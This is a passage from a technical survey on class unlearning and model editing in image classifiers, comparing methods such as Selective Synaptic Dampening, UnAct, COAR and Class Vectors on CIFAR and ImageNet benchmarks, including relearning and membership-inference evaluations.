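How much a class depends on a few units can also vary between copies of the same network. Meyes and colleagues trained 20 more copies of their digit network from different starting weights. In each copy, they removed each of the 20 first-layer units in turn, recorded how much accuracy dropped for each digit, and measured the spread of those drops across units. A wide spread means that the digit depends heavily on some units and little on others. On average, the spread was wider for ones and fours than for twos, but individual networks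 departed from this pattern so much that they call the selectivity "rather unique to each network".

Changing how a network is trained can move the important units to different layers. Wang and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 with MAE-B/16, which has an almost identical structure. Both models learned to classify ImageNet, but MAE-B/16 first learned to fill in hidden parts of images. For each image, they selected the five neurons with the greatest individual influence. The layers that supplied most of these neurons in one model supplied few in the other. Removing a path of one neuron per layer lowered accuracy by 26.5 points in MAE-B/16 and by 2.4 points in ViT-B/16. These differences come from the training method and not just from the random start, but they show that the architecture and the list of classes don't determine where the influential units are.

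An engineer who retrains a classifier therefore has to locate the units for each class again. To check whether a class has been deleted, the engineer has to compare the edited network's behaviour and the information in its layers with those of a network trained from scratch without that class. A unit-by-unit comparison would not work, because the units would differ even if the deletion were perfect.

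## Deleting a class by weakening its units

Class unlearning means changing a trained classifier so that it behaves as if its training data had never included one class. A classifier's owner might want this because a privacy law requires it or the class is out of date. The surest way is to discard the class's images and train a new network from scratch. Quicker methods edit the existing network, and researchers judge them by how closely the result matches the new network, called the retrained reference.

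The ski resort experiment showed that small groups of units can be necessary for recognising a class, so weakening those units seems a natural, quick way to delete it. For class unlearning, the edited network should not only fail to recognise the deleted class but also respond to images of every other class as the reference network does, and it should contain no more information about the deleted class than the reference network does.

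### The distance to retraining

Muizz and colleagues measure how close an edited network comes to the reference by adding two gaps in test accuracy:

Δ = |*A*_r − *A*_r*| + |*A*_f − *A*_f*|

Here *A*_r is accuracy on the retained classes, *A*_f is accuracy on the deleted ("forgotten") class, and the asterisk marks the retrained reference. The reference never learned to output the deleted label, so *A*_f* is zero and the second gap equals *A*_f. For example, an unedited ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 scored 95.16% on the retained classes and 93.28% on the class to be deleted, averaged over five choices of that class. The references scored 95.60% and 0%, so the distance before editing was 0.44 + 93.28, or 93.72 points.

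An edit can also suppress a class so strongly that the edit becomes detectable. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, repeat a warning from earlier work about a network that recognises other aircraft but labels a Boeing as a mushroom. A network that had never seen a Boeing would probably choose another aircraft, so an attacker can infer from the mushroom label that someone has tampered with the class.

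Membership inference attacks, which use a network's outputs to predict whether an image was in its training data, show a similar pattern. Muizz and colleagues ran one on the deleted class's training images from CIFAR-10. It labelled 30.4% of them as training images for the retrained reference networks, which had not been trained on them, but at most 0.9% for networks edited by three different methods. This difference makes the edited networks easy to tell apart from retrained ones, even though a lower figure looks like better privacy.

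### Suppressing a class and removing it

An edit suppresses a class if the network stops giving its label, and removes the class if the internal layers also lose what they learned from its images. Δ measures only suppression. A made-up network shows how far apart the two can be. Its last hidden layer has three units, which detect wheels, cargo beds and legs, and it computes three logits:

- truck = wheels + 2 × cargo bed
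- car = 1.5 × wheels
- horse = 2 × legs

For a picture of a truck, the wheel and cargo bed units each output 2 and the leg unit outputs 0. The truck logit is 6 and the car logit is 3, so the network classifies the picture as a truck. For a picture of a car, only the wheel unit is active. The car logit is 3 and the truck logit is 2, so the network classifies the picture as a car.

Suppose an editor subtracts 100 from the truck logit. The network now labels every truck as a car and still gets cars and horses right. A network trained only on cars and horses would probably do the same, so Δ would be zero. But the cargo bed unit still outputs 2 for trucks and 0 for everything else. Adding the 100 back restores the class completely.

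Suppose the editor instead multiplies the cargo bed unit's incoming and outgoing weights by 0.1. Its output on trucks falls from 2 to 0.2, and its contribution to the truck logit falls from 4 to 0.04. The truck logit is now 2.04, below the car logit of 3, so the classifier outputs "car". But the unit still outputs 0.2 for trucks and 0 for everything else, so a new classifier trained on these three units would find every truck. Weakening units next to the output can therefore have much the same effect as lowering the logit, even though it changes the units themselves.

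### Pruning followed by retraining

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Unlearning via Class-Discriminative Pruning*, were among the first to delete classes by removing channels. They worked on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared network without sharing their images. Each device runs its own images through the network and reports how active each channel is, on average, for each class. A central server combines these reports and scores the channels with TF-IDF, a formula from text search:

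TF-IDF = (share of the document made up by the word) × log(number of documents / number containing the word)

Channels stand in for words and classes for documents. A channel scores highly for "cat" if it responds strongly to cats and to few other classes. A channel active for every class scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The server removes the channels with the highest scores for the unwanted class, and the devices then fine-tune the network (train it a little further) on images of the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, this was about 8 to 10 times as fast as retraining, with no loss of accuracy.

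The fine-tuning makes it hard to tell how much the choice of channels matters. Foster and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a ResNet-18 for five epochs on every CIFAR-100 class except "rocket", without selecting any particular weights or channels. Accuracy on "rocket" fell from 80.9% to zero, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.3% to 64.1%. This shows that a network can stop predicting a class just from further training without it.

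The same problem affects a much newer method. Tai, Zheng and Yeh (2026), in *PruneForget*, combine unlearning with pruning, on the theory that the parameters that store unwanted information are good ones to remove. Their method scores each group of linked parameters by the square root of a ratio:

*S* = √(*G*_f / *G*_r)

*G*_f is the sum of the squared gradients of a loss with respect to the group's parameters. Minimizing this loss would make the network's predictions on the deleted images uniform. *G*_r is the same sum for the ordinary loss on the other images. A high score means the group matters more to the deleted images than to the rest.

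PruneForget first trains the network with a penalty that pushes high-scoring groups towards zero. It then divides each group's usual pruning importance by a rescaled version of the score, which makes high-scoring groups more likely to be pruned. A final round of training raises the error on the deleted images and restores accuracy on the others. In ResNet-18, the method removes half of the channels in every layer. Removing this many channels changes accuracy by itself, so Tai and colleagues compare the result with a reference model that they retrained and then pruned.

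In tests that deleted one CIFAR-10 class, PruneForget's average gap from this reference was 0.14 points. Pruning the original network with no unlearning objective gave a gap of 0.15. The error on the deleted class was 100% in both cases, so the ordinary pruning presumably also trained on the retained classes alone. When a whole class is deleted, long training without that class seems to account for nearly all of the closeness to the reference. The score was much more useful for deleting a random half of the training images regardless of class, where giving every group the same score raised the gap from 0.06 to 0.73 points.

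### Weakening weights without retraining

Methods that skip the retraining give a cleaner test of the edit, because any forgetting must come from it. Foster and colleagues' Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) edits individual weights. It first estimates each weight's importance from Fisher information, here the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to that weight. A weight is important if small changes to it would strongly affect the predictions.

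SSD computes this importance once over the full training set (*I*_all) and once over the images to be deleted (*I*_f). It changes only weights for which

*I*_f > α × *I*_all

and multiplies each of them by

β = min(λ × *I*_all / *I*_f, 1).

With α = 10 and λ = 1, SSD leaves a weight unchanged if it is five times as important to the deleted class as to the data in general. If the weight is 20 times as important, SSD multiplies it by 0.05, and it shrinks more specialised weights even further.

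To delete "rocket" from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, selective synaptic dampening (SSD) changed 1.7% of the weights. Accuracy fell to zero on "rocket" and from 76.3% to 74.5% on the other classes. The reference scored 72.8% on those other classes. The edit took two minutes, while retraining took half an hour.

Gong, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning*, prepare the network for class deletion by adding a penalty during the original training. The penalty is ‖*WW*ᵀ − *I*‖, where each row of *W* holds the weights of one filter and *I* is the identity matrix. It is smallest when the filters in a layer are perpendicular to each other, which should reduce the overlap between them.

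To delete a class, they take each filter's highest activation in an image, average it over images of the class, and subtract the same average for the other classes. They then weaken the filters with the largest differences. If they select *N* filters in a layer, the filter in place *k* keeps a fraction 1 − *S*_k of its weights, where

*S*_k = max(λ, 1 − *k*/*N*).

With ten filters and λ = 0.4, the top filter keeps 10% of its original strength, the fifth keeps 50%, and the sixth through tenth each keep 60%.

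In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, weakening 5% of the filters in this way reduced accuracy on the deleted class to zero in about an eighth of a second. Accuracy on the other classes was 90.3%, against 92.3% for the reference. The preparation helped, since the same edit to an ordinarily trained network left 43.3% accuracy on the deleted class. Because the method depends on this preparation, it is no use for a classifier that has already finished ordinary training.

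Gong and colleagues' results also show that the filters they selected were not specific to the class. When they set the same filters to zero instead of weakening them, accuracy on the other nine classes dropped from 90.3% to 66.5%. Weakening the filters works because the deleted class depends on them more than the other classes do, so its accuracy falls first.

### UnAct

UnAct, the method that Muizz and colleagues published in October 2026, is the closest of these methods to the idea of giving a class its own units and then weakening them. It needs only images of the class to be deleted, and it computes no gradients. In ResNet-18 it edits the 512 channels of the last residual block, whose averages feed directly into the logits. Each round has three steps:

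1. Run the images through the network and record each channel's mean activation.
2. Select the channels with the highest means, such as the top 1%.
3. Multiply their incoming and outgoing weights by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

UnAct then scores the edited network again. The channels it has just weakened usually score lower, so later rounds mostly select new ones. On CIFAR-10, the best setting was 20 rounds with γ = 0.01. Each round selects six channels, so 20 rounds weaken up to 120, nearly a quarter of the layer.

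Muizz and colleagues compared UnAct with SSD and a variant of SSD that needs no labels. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-20, which groups CIFAR-100's images into 20 broader classes. They also tested ViT-B/16. The table gives Δ in percentage points, averaged over five deleted classes.

| Method and images supplied | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-20 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 |
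|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnAct, whole class | 0.08 | 0.80 | 1.15 | 11.49 |
| SSD, whole class | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 33.74 |
| Label-free SSD, whole class | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.38 | – |
| UnAct, five images | 0.21 | 0.77 | 1.37 | 12.63 |
| SSD, five images | 89.85 | 72.95 | 46.14 | 88.78 or more |
| Label-free SSD, five images | 67.07 | 7.55 | 0.44 | – |

When the whole class was available, all three methods came close to retraining on ResNet-18. The smallest differences between them mean little. UnAct's lead of 0.03 points over label-free SSD on CIFAR-10 corresponds to about three of the 9,000 test images from retained classes. Muizz and colleagues also chose every method's settings on those test images and trained with a single random seed.

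The rise from 0.08 on CIFAR-10 to 1.15 on CIFAR-100 fits the earlier evidence that classes share units. On CIFAR-10, the quarter of channels most active for a class accounted for 83.7% of that class's total activation and 19.1% of the activation on other classes. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 64.0% and 25.2%. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes for the same 512 channels, so fewer channels can be specific to one class.

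Averages may also hide large losses in a few classes. On CIFAR-100, UnAct lowered mean accuracy on the 99 retained classes by 0.75 points, from 77.31% to 76.56%. The mean would fall by the same amount if one class lost about 74 points, nearly all the accuracy of an average class, and the other 98 were unchanged.

#### Five images instead of a whole class

The methods differed most when they had few images. On CIFAR-10, UnAct was almost as close to retraining with five images as with all 5,000. SSD and its label-free variant badly damaged the network when deleting some classes, and left it largely able to recognise others it was meant to delete. In the worst case, the label-free variant reduced mean accuracy on the retained classes to 11.3%, about the same as guessing among nine classes. Such a network also scores zero on the deleted class, so forgetting has to be judged alongside accuracy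 on the retained classes.

SSD's formula suggests a reason for the collapse. If the images to be deleted make up a share *p* of the training set, they contribute at least *p* × *I*_f to the overall importance *I*_all. The ratio *I*_f/*I*_all therefore cannot exceed 1/*p*. For a whole class, that limit is 10 on CIFAR-10, 20 on CIFAR-20 and 100 on CIFAR-100. The best thresholds that Muizz and colleagues found for SSD were 8, 15 and 50, and at thresholds of 10 and 20 it deleted almost nothing on the first two datasets. (The limits are only approximate here, because they computed gradients over batches of images.)

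With five images out of 50,000, the limit rises to 10,000. A threshold of 8, which only the most specialised weights could exceed before, may now also admit many weights that are important for other classes. Retuning the threshold for each number of images, using the retrained reference as a guide, helped little. With five images, SSD's distance on CIFAR-10 was still 87.5 points. UnAct avoids this problem because it selects a fixed percentage of channels regardless of the number of images.

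#### Why activation failed on the transformer

Choosing units by activation failed on ViT-B/16 partly because the transformer's MLP units use GELU, an activation function that can output small negative numbers. Most units in the late blocks have a negative mean output. Weakening such a unit moves its output up towards zero, which raises its score, so the next round may select it again instead of a different unit.

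That explanation was incomplete, because counting only positive activations also failed, with a Δ of 95.41. In ResNet-18, the edited channels feed directly into the logits, and their activations can't be negative. In the transformer, a unit affects the logits only through its outgoing weights, which add a vector to the residual stream. A very active unit may add a vector whose direction has little to do with the class.

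Muizz and colleagues therefore replaced the score with an estimate of what each unit adds to the class's logit. They multiply the unit's output at the classification token by the match between its outgoing weights and the direction that raises the logit, then divide by the scale of the network's final normalisation step. Melander and colleagues likewise found that contributions are a better guide than activations in most late layers.

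The new score reduced Δ to 11.49, but the result is still poor. Accuracy on the retained classes was 91.9%, compared with 98.5% for the reference, and accuracy on the deleted class was still 5.0%. SSD did worse on average because it collapsed the network when deleting one class and left 43% accuracy on another. The new score also makes UnAct more like a direct edit of the logit, because it selects units by how much they raise the logit.

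### What a single logit achieves

To find out what Δ measures, Muizz and colleagues tried the simplest edit possible, which was to disable only the deleted class's logit by setting its weights to zero and its bias to −10,000. The distance to retraining was 0.09 on CIFAR-10, 0.25 on CIFAR-20 and 0.33 on CIFAR-100. No method in the table improves on these distances by more than a few hundredths of a point, and UnAct does clearly worse on the two harder tasks. The edit also needs no images, so it can't collapse when images are scarce.

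Disabling the logit even reproduced the reference's mistakes better than UnAct did. On CIFAR-10, its labels for the deleted class's test images matched the reference's 62.4% of the time, compared with 65.5% for SSD and 31.4% for UnAct. In the Boeing example, UnAct would more often give the aircraft a label that a retrained network would not.

UnAct changes the units' incoming weights as well as their outgoing weights, which are the last-layer weights that produce the logits. How much the incoming weights matter depends on the task. When Muizz and colleagues applied only UnAct's changes to the outgoing weights, accuracy on the deleted class fell to 0.6% on CIFAR-10, but only to 20.2% on CIFAR-20 and 41.4% on CIFAR-100, where the incoming weights had to change as well.

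#### Probing the features

A linear probe can test whether information about the deleted class remains in the network. Muizz and colleagues trained one on each network's last hidden layer to separate the deleted class from all the others. They report its AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random image of the class a higher score than a random image of another class. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The probe's AUROC was about 0.98 or higher after every deletion method.

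A good probe score alone doesn't show that a network retains information from its training on a class. The retrained references were trained without the class, yet they scored between 0.956 and 0.977. Features learned from cars and ships, for example, may be enough to pick out trucks. The relevant measure is how far a network's score exceeds the reference score. The difference was at most a few hundredths, and the scores are too close together to rank the methods.

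#### Relearning the class

Relearning separates the networks far better. Muizz and colleagues fine-tuned each ResNet-18 for ten steps, each using five images of the deleted class mixed with images of other classes. They then measured accuracy on the deleted class:

| Dataset | Retrained reference | After SSD | After UnAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 68.1% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-20 | 0.0% | 41.3% | 33.2% |
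| CIFAR-100 | 1.2% | 40.2% | 83.6% |

In ViT-B/16, five steps brought the class back to 87.3% after UnAct and 33.6% after SSD, while the reference stayed at zero. The edited networks had clearly kept something from their training on the class that the references never had. Some of it may be in the weights of the class's logit rather than in the features, since training the reference would have pushed that logit down on every image. Either way, anyone with the weights and a few images could undo most of the deletion in moments.

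### Tests in which cutting the output fails

Disabling a logit works so well in these experiments because each class has its own logit. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, designed a test in which classes share logits. They trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to read handwritten digits, but grouped the ten digits into five pairs and gave each pair one label. If 3 shares a label with 8, disabling that output would also destroy recognition of 8s. To remove only 3s, an edit has to target something earlier in the network that distinguishes them from 8s.

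Li and colleagues searched for a small set of connections to cut, using only 30 images of the digit 3 and ordinary training data. They started with every connection intact and let training weaken some of them, rewarding errors on the 3s and penalising errors on other images. A further penalty kept the number of cuts low. The final edit removed 400 of about 38,000 connections. Accuracy on new 3s fell from nearly perfect to 21%, close to the 20% expected from guessing, while accuracy on the other digits fell only from 99% to 97%.

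This is better evidence of a localised edit than a Δ near zero, though the network is tiny and the edit removes single weights instead of whole units. Li and colleagues say they aim to break a behaviour, not to erase information, and they did not check whether a probe could still identify the 3s.

Foster and colleagues ran a comparable test on larger networks. CIFAR-20 groups rockets with four other vehicle classes, so they tried to use SSD to delete rockets while keeping the other four. Disabling the group's logit would prevent the network from classifying those four correctly too.

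In this test the reference still gets some images of the deleted class right, because what it learned from the rest of the group carries over. In ResNet-18, it assigned 10.7% of rockets to the right group. When Foster and colleagues instead deleted "sea" from a group of outdoor scenes, the reference got 91.5% right. SSD left 2.2% for rockets and 75.4% for the sea, so it removed too much both times. By the formula for Δ, its distances from the reference were 9.5 points for rockets and 16.5 for the sea. In a vision transformer they were 17.7 and 3.0. When Foster and colleagues deleted whole groups from the same networks, the distances were between 0.9 and 1.7 points. Matching a retrained network is evidently much harder when the deleted class has no output of its own.

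### When stopping the prediction is enough

Defenders of these methods can argue that many owners only need the label to disappear. A shop that no longer sells fax machines wants its classifier to stop outputting "fax machine", whether or not the network can still recognise one. Muizz and colleagues take this position on their own results, and use Δ only to show that a network no longer predicts a class. The argument is reasonable, but it weakens the case for looking for class-specific units, because if the class has its own logit, disabling that logit removes the label at least as well.

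Foster and colleagues make a stronger argument, based on privacy. They hold that a network may keep general knowledge, such as the shape of a person, as long as it loses the specialised knowledge that identifies a particular person, such as Jane Smith. The reference network, retrained without the deleted class, supports part of this argument because its features can still separate that class from others. It would be unreasonable to require an edited network to separate the class less well than the retrained one does.

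But the argument depends on the edit actually removing the specialised part. In one of their experiments, each class was a single celebrity, and SSD reduced accuracy on the deleted face to zero while keeping 98.4% accuracy on the others. The network had stopped naming the person, but these accuracies don't measure whether it would relearn the face from a few photographs faster than a network that had never seen it. SSD failed that test in the CIFAR experiments.

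## Correcting predictions by editing located components

The owner of a classifier often wants to correct a mistake rather than delete a class. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a volleyball "basketball", and the owner has only that one photograph. Training all the weights on it can make the network overfit, so an editor changes a small part of the network instead. The correction should also apply to photographs of other volleyballs.

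### Three tests of an edit

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, judge an edit by three tests:

- *Reliability*: the edited network gives the right label for the picture used to make the edit.
- *Generalisation*: it also gives the right label for similar pictures, such as other volleyballs that it used to call basketballs.
- *Locality*: its predictions on unrelated pictures stay the same.

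An edit can easily pass some of these tests while failing another. A lookup table that stores the one photograph with its correct label is reliable and local, but it doesn't generalise. Subtracting a large number from the "basketball" logit would probably correct the labels of many volleyballs, but the network would then mislabel every basketball.

The locality score also depends on the test images. The network classifies most ImageNet validation images with a wide margin, so even an imprecise edit leaves those predictions unchanged. Yang and colleagues therefore measure locality on 2,071 images for which the unedited network nearly predicted another label.

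An edit can pass all three tests even if its location was unimportant, so the tests don't replace a comparison with an equally large edit elsewhere.

### Scoring components with random ablations

Shah and colleagues call their method for locating components COAR, short for component attribution via regression. For one image and a ResNet-50, it works as follows:

1. Set a random 5% of the network's 22,720 filters to zero and record the correct-class margin.
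2. Restore the filters and repeat with new random sets, 100,000 times in all.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the margin from the filters left intact:

margin ≈ *b* + sum of *w*_i over all intact filters *i*

A filter with a positive score *w*_i supports the correct label on this image, and one with a negative score works against it.

The model leaves out interactions between filters, so Shah and colleagues checked its predictions on new random ablations. The correlation between predicted and actual margins averaged 0.65. When they scored each filter by ablating it alone, the correlation was only 0.34. Redundancy may explain much of this difference, since some of the random sets include both a filter and its backup.

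To make an edit, they compute these scores for a few target images, whose predictions should change, and a few reference images, whose predictions should not. They then compare the two groups for each filter:

τ = (mean score on targets − mean score on references) / standard error of the difference

The score τ is the statistic from an ordinary two-sample *t*-test. The method ablates the filters with the lowest τ to raise the margins on the target images, or those with the highest τ to lower them. The edit involves no further training.

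#### From one picture to a whole class

Ablating three filters changed one prediction from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen" and left the average margin on other images unchanged. Shah and colleagues could correct every misclassified ImageNet validation image in this way, one at a time, with a median drop in accuracy of at most 0.2%. A 0.2% drop on the 50,000 validation images is 100 images, so correcting one picture could cause dozens of new mistakes. The ballpoint pen edit most affected pictures of pen-like objects, raising the margin for some and lowering it for others.

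One experiment used ten target images and 50 reference images for the class "chain-link fence". Ablating eight filters lowered accuracy on the class from 66% to 20%, while overall accuracy held. No other class had a significant drop in accuracy, which is much better evidence of a targeted edit than an unchanged average. The effect carried over to sketches of the same objects. The experiment was repeated on three more classes, including "revolver", with 15 filters ablated for each. For these classes, the only accuracy reported for the other images is an average, which could hide damage to a similar class such as "rifle".

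The same procedure corrected several kinds of systematic error:

| Network and problem | Components ablated | Accuracy on the problem images | Cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, water birds photographed on land | 210 | 64% to 83% | No drop in average accuracy |
| ResNet-50, blond men in a set of celebrity portraits | 26 | 47% to 85% | 5% drop in overall accuracy |
| ResNet-18, a planted blue square that triggers the label "airplane" | 25 | 37% to 84% | At most 1% |
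| CLIP transformer, objects with misleading text added digitally | 300 | 51% to 89% | No drop on images without the text |

(In the first two rows, accuracy is for whichever group of images the network does worst on.)

In at least three of these cases, the network relies on a shortcut, such as the background or the blue square. Ablation suits these problems because it removes a signal the network doesn't need, but it can't add a feature the network never learned.

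Shah and colleagues take their results as evidence that localisation helps with editing, but they don't compare their edits with ablating the same number of random filters. COAR would almost certainly do better, since ablating eight random filters out of 22,720 would hardly affect the network's predictions of "chain-link fence". A harder test would be to compare COAR with fine-tuning the network on the same few images, or with simply lowering the "chain-link fence" logit.

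### Rewriting a layer

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, edit the network's treatment of a concept that appears in many classes, such as snow. They adapted a method for networks that generate images. It treats a layer as a memory that stores pairs of vectors. The vector that enters the layer at one position in the image is the key, and the vector that leaves it is the value. To make a classifier treat snowy roads like ordinary ones, an editor takes these steps:

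1. Take a picture of a vehicle on a road and make a copy with snow covering the road.
2. Record the keys from the copy and the values from the original.
3. Change the layer's weights so that the snowy keys produce the ordinary values.

The new weights are

*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*d*)ᵀ

where *W* holds the old weights, *d* is the main direction of the snowy keys, and *C* summarises the keys found in other images. The vector Λ determines what the edit adds to the layer's output, and an optimiser searches for the best one. This is called a rank-one update because the whole change is the product of one column of numbers and one row.

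For any key *k*, the edit adds Λ times the number (*C*⁻¹*d*)·*k*. Suppose a key has only two entries, one for pale surfaces and one for snow texture, and a snowy road has the key (1, 1). Pale surfaces are common in other images, so let *C* have 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *C*⁻¹*d* is then proportional to (1/9, 1). The edit has a strength of 10/9 on the snowy road and 1/9 on a pale wall with the key (1, 0), so it affects the wall a tenth as much. Without *C*, it would affect the wall half as much as the road.

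The update can change every weight in the layer. The editor doesn't select any units and has to locate only a layer and a direction in that layer's input.

#### Comparison with fine-tuning

Santurkar and colleagues used a single altered picture of a police van to edit a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They then tested the edited network on real photographs of seven other classes in snow, including school buses and fire trucks. The edit reduced errors in several of these classes, while fine-tuning on the same picture didn't help. The edit also did little harm to accuracy on images in which snow belongs, with the network classifying three fewer of 246 ImageNet images containing snow correctly.

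They also tested CLIP, which labels various household objects "iPod" if someone sticks a piece of paper with that word on them. One edit, which mapped the text to a blank area, corrected all of these errors in their photographs. Fine-tuning the chosen layer and all later ones also corrected many errors, but some of the resulting networks associated the text with "teapot", the label of the training picture, or became worse at recognising real iPods.

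A larger experiment compared editing with fine-tuning on existing images in which one concept had been altered, for example by giving wheels a wooden texture. Each method used a few examples from one class, and both corrected many errors in that class. In other classes containing the same concept, editing with only three examples often corrected more than 20% of the errors, while fine-tuning typically caused more errors than it fixed. Editing probably carries over to other classes because it uses no labels, whereas fine-tuning trains the network to give one particular label.

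One fine-tuning baseline, like the rewrite, changed only one layer. Its failure shows that the kind of change matters, but it doesn't show that the rewrite was in the right place.

#### Which parts of the localisation helped

Santurkar and colleagues found that editing worked noticeably better in later layers, and they used the last one for both the snow and the iPod edits. They found this by trying several layers rather than by measuring where the network stores information about snow.

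They also varied how narrow the edit was. Removing the rank-one limit made the edit much less effective, probably because the network then overfitted to the few examples. Restricting the edit to the part of the image that contained the concept, as the original method did, also made the results worse. They suggest that including the rest of the image helps to preserve the layer's normal behaviour. None of these experiments replaced the direction for snow with a random one, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from finding the right direction.

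### Learning where to edit a transformer

Rewriting a layer requires knowing which concept caused the error and having a matching picture without that concept. Yang and colleagues' method requires only the misclassified picture and its correct label.

One study first looked for the best layers to edit in a ViT-B/16 by fine-tuning three consecutive blocks at a time on 100 pictures of volleyballs that the network had labelled "basketball". Editing MLP blocks 8 to 10 gave the best balance between generalisation and locality, while editing attention blocks did more harm to unrelated predictions.

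Within those three blocks, a second network called a hypernetwork selects which weights to change. Its input is the transformer's final features for the misclassified picture. It selects or leaves out each MLP unit's incoming and outgoing weights separately, which makes 18,432 choices at 3,072 units per block. The editor then fine-tunes only the selected weights on that picture.

The hypernetwork has to learn from many errors, and real ones are hard to collect. Yang and colleagues therefore created artificial ones by pasting a patch of one image onto another, which changes the transformer's predicted probabilities. They trained the hypernetwork to select weights that could be fine-tuned for five steps to restore the original probabilities, with a penalty for selecting many weights. Training took about nine hours on one GPU.

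#### The benchmark

To find natural errors, the researchers compared the transformer's labels with those of a stronger network and checked the correct labels by hand. This gave 2,354 photographs in 16 groups, each with one kind of confusion, such as dumbbells that the transformer labels "barbell". They added 860 AI-generated oil paintings and 1,092 AI-generated pictures of objects under stage lighting. For each picture, they edited a fresh copy of the transformer and tested it on the rest of the group and on the borderline images.

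The baselines included fine-tuning all of MLP blocks 8 to 10, two methods that select weights using gradients, and several methods from research on language models. Nearly all of them corrected the picture used for the edit, so they hardly differed in reliability. They did differ in how much locality they lost for a given amount of generalisation, and the hypernetwork gave the best trade-off. But some of the language-model methods changed only the last MLP block or the last three, so their poorer results could be partly due to the choice of layers.

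The selected weights overlapped substantially for pictures in the same group and much less for pictures in different groups. The selection therefore depends on the type of mistake, but this alone doesn't show that editing the selected weights works better than editing others.

### A class as a direction

Kim and Do don't look for units at all. They treat a class as a direction in the network's last hidden layer, which they call its Class Vector:

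κ_c = (mean features of class *c* after fine-tuning) − (mean features of class *c* before fine-tuning)

For example, if fine-tuning moves the average features of rockets from (1, 1) to (1, 5), the Class Vector for rockets is (0, 4). To make the network forget rockets, the method subtracts 1.5 times this vector, which moves the average to (1, −1), past its position before fine-tuning.

Researchers can also combine vectors. They subtract the vector for ordinary buses from the vector for buses in snow, which leaves roughly the contribution of snow. They then subtract this difference from the features of snowy pictures.

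There are two ways to apply an edit. One shifts an image's features during classification if they are similar enough to the class average. The other trains a few weights to produce the same shift permanently. Training only the last normalisation layer, which has about 1,500 parameters, is enough to make the classifier forget a class.

#### Why classes might be nearly independent

Kim and Do give a proof that a Class Vector is nearly perpendicular to the features of every other class. It rests on three assumptions:

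- Before fine-tuning, all classes have almost the same average features.
- After fine-tuning, the class averages are evenly spaced around a common centre, a pattern called neural collapse.
- Fine-tuning moves this centre very little compared with the individual classes.

Under these assumptions, each Class Vector points from the centre to its own class. With *K* evenly spaced classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of these vectors is −1/(*K* − 1), which is −0.11 for ten classes and −0.001 for 1,000. A cosine of zero means the vectors are perpendicular.

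Even spacing is a strong assumption, because it places "revolver" as far from "rifle" as from "zebra". Evidence that similar classes share units and circuits suggests that real networks satisfy this assumption only roughly. Kim and Do acknowledge that the assumption may fail for classes with highly varied images, noisy labels or few examples.

Under ideal neural collapse, the last layer's weights for a class point in the same direction as its Class Vector, so subtracting the vector has much the same effect as lowering the class's logit. Class deletion is therefore an easy test of the method, since disabling the logit already works well.

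#### Results and baselines

In ViT-B/16, the version without training reduced accuracy on the deleted class to zero for handwritten digits, satellite images and traffic signs, and lowered accuracy on the other classes by at most 0.6 points. It was less effective on a set of aerial scenes with 45 classes, where accuracy on the deleted classes still averaged 28.2%. When Kim and Do trained a random vector of the same length into the weights, accuracy on the deleted class changed by less than two points in every task, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

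The snow and text experiments are more informative because lowering a single logit wouldn't correct the errors in them. The table shows average accuracy across three CLIP transformers of different designs. "DirMatch" trains the features of each snowy or text-covered picture to match those of normal pictures, without using a Class Vector. The last row shows results for the version of Class Vectors that changes the weights.

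| Method | Snow, ViT-B/16 | Snow, ViT-B/32 | Snow, ViT-L/14 | Text, ViT-B/16 | Text, ViT-B/32 | Text, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 55.2% | 53.4% | 60.2% | 48.9% | 76.7% | 38.9% |
| Retraining on the few available images | 55.8% | 55.8% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 66.7% | 98.8% |
| Random vector | 26.2% | 16.2% | 49.7% | 41.1% | 74.4% | 33.3% |
| DirMatch | 72.0% | 73.9% | 74.6% | 97.7% | 91.1% | 87.8% |
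| Class Vector | 72.7% | 76.2% | 78.3% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 93.3% |

Class Vectors easily beat random vectors, but on the snow problem they lead DirMatch by only 0.7 to 3.7 points, or one to four of the roughly 105 test images. Most of the improvement therefore comes from moving the features towards those of normal images, and the Class Vector adds little. On the text problem the lead is larger in two of the networks, but in ViT-L/14 plain retraining did best.

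The advantage over retraining also depends on having few images. Kim and Do found that retraining caught up once it could use more than about 35% of the available images. Their main comparisons don't include an edit that selects units, so it's unclear from those comparisons whether directions work better than units for the same correction.

### Whether the right place matters

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a successful edit to the units that supposedly hold a concept doesn't confirm that the concept is there, because the same edit might work as well or better elsewhere in the network.

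They tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model. They used causal tracing to locate each fact. For "Paris is in France", they added noise to the model's representation of "Paris", which lowered the probability of "France". They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring MLP layers and measured how much of the probability returned. Separately, they edited each fact at several layers, replacing the correct answer with a false one.

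Edits generally did not succeed more often at layers that restored more of the probability, as they should have if tracing showed where to edit. The correlation between restored probability and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual place for such edits, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

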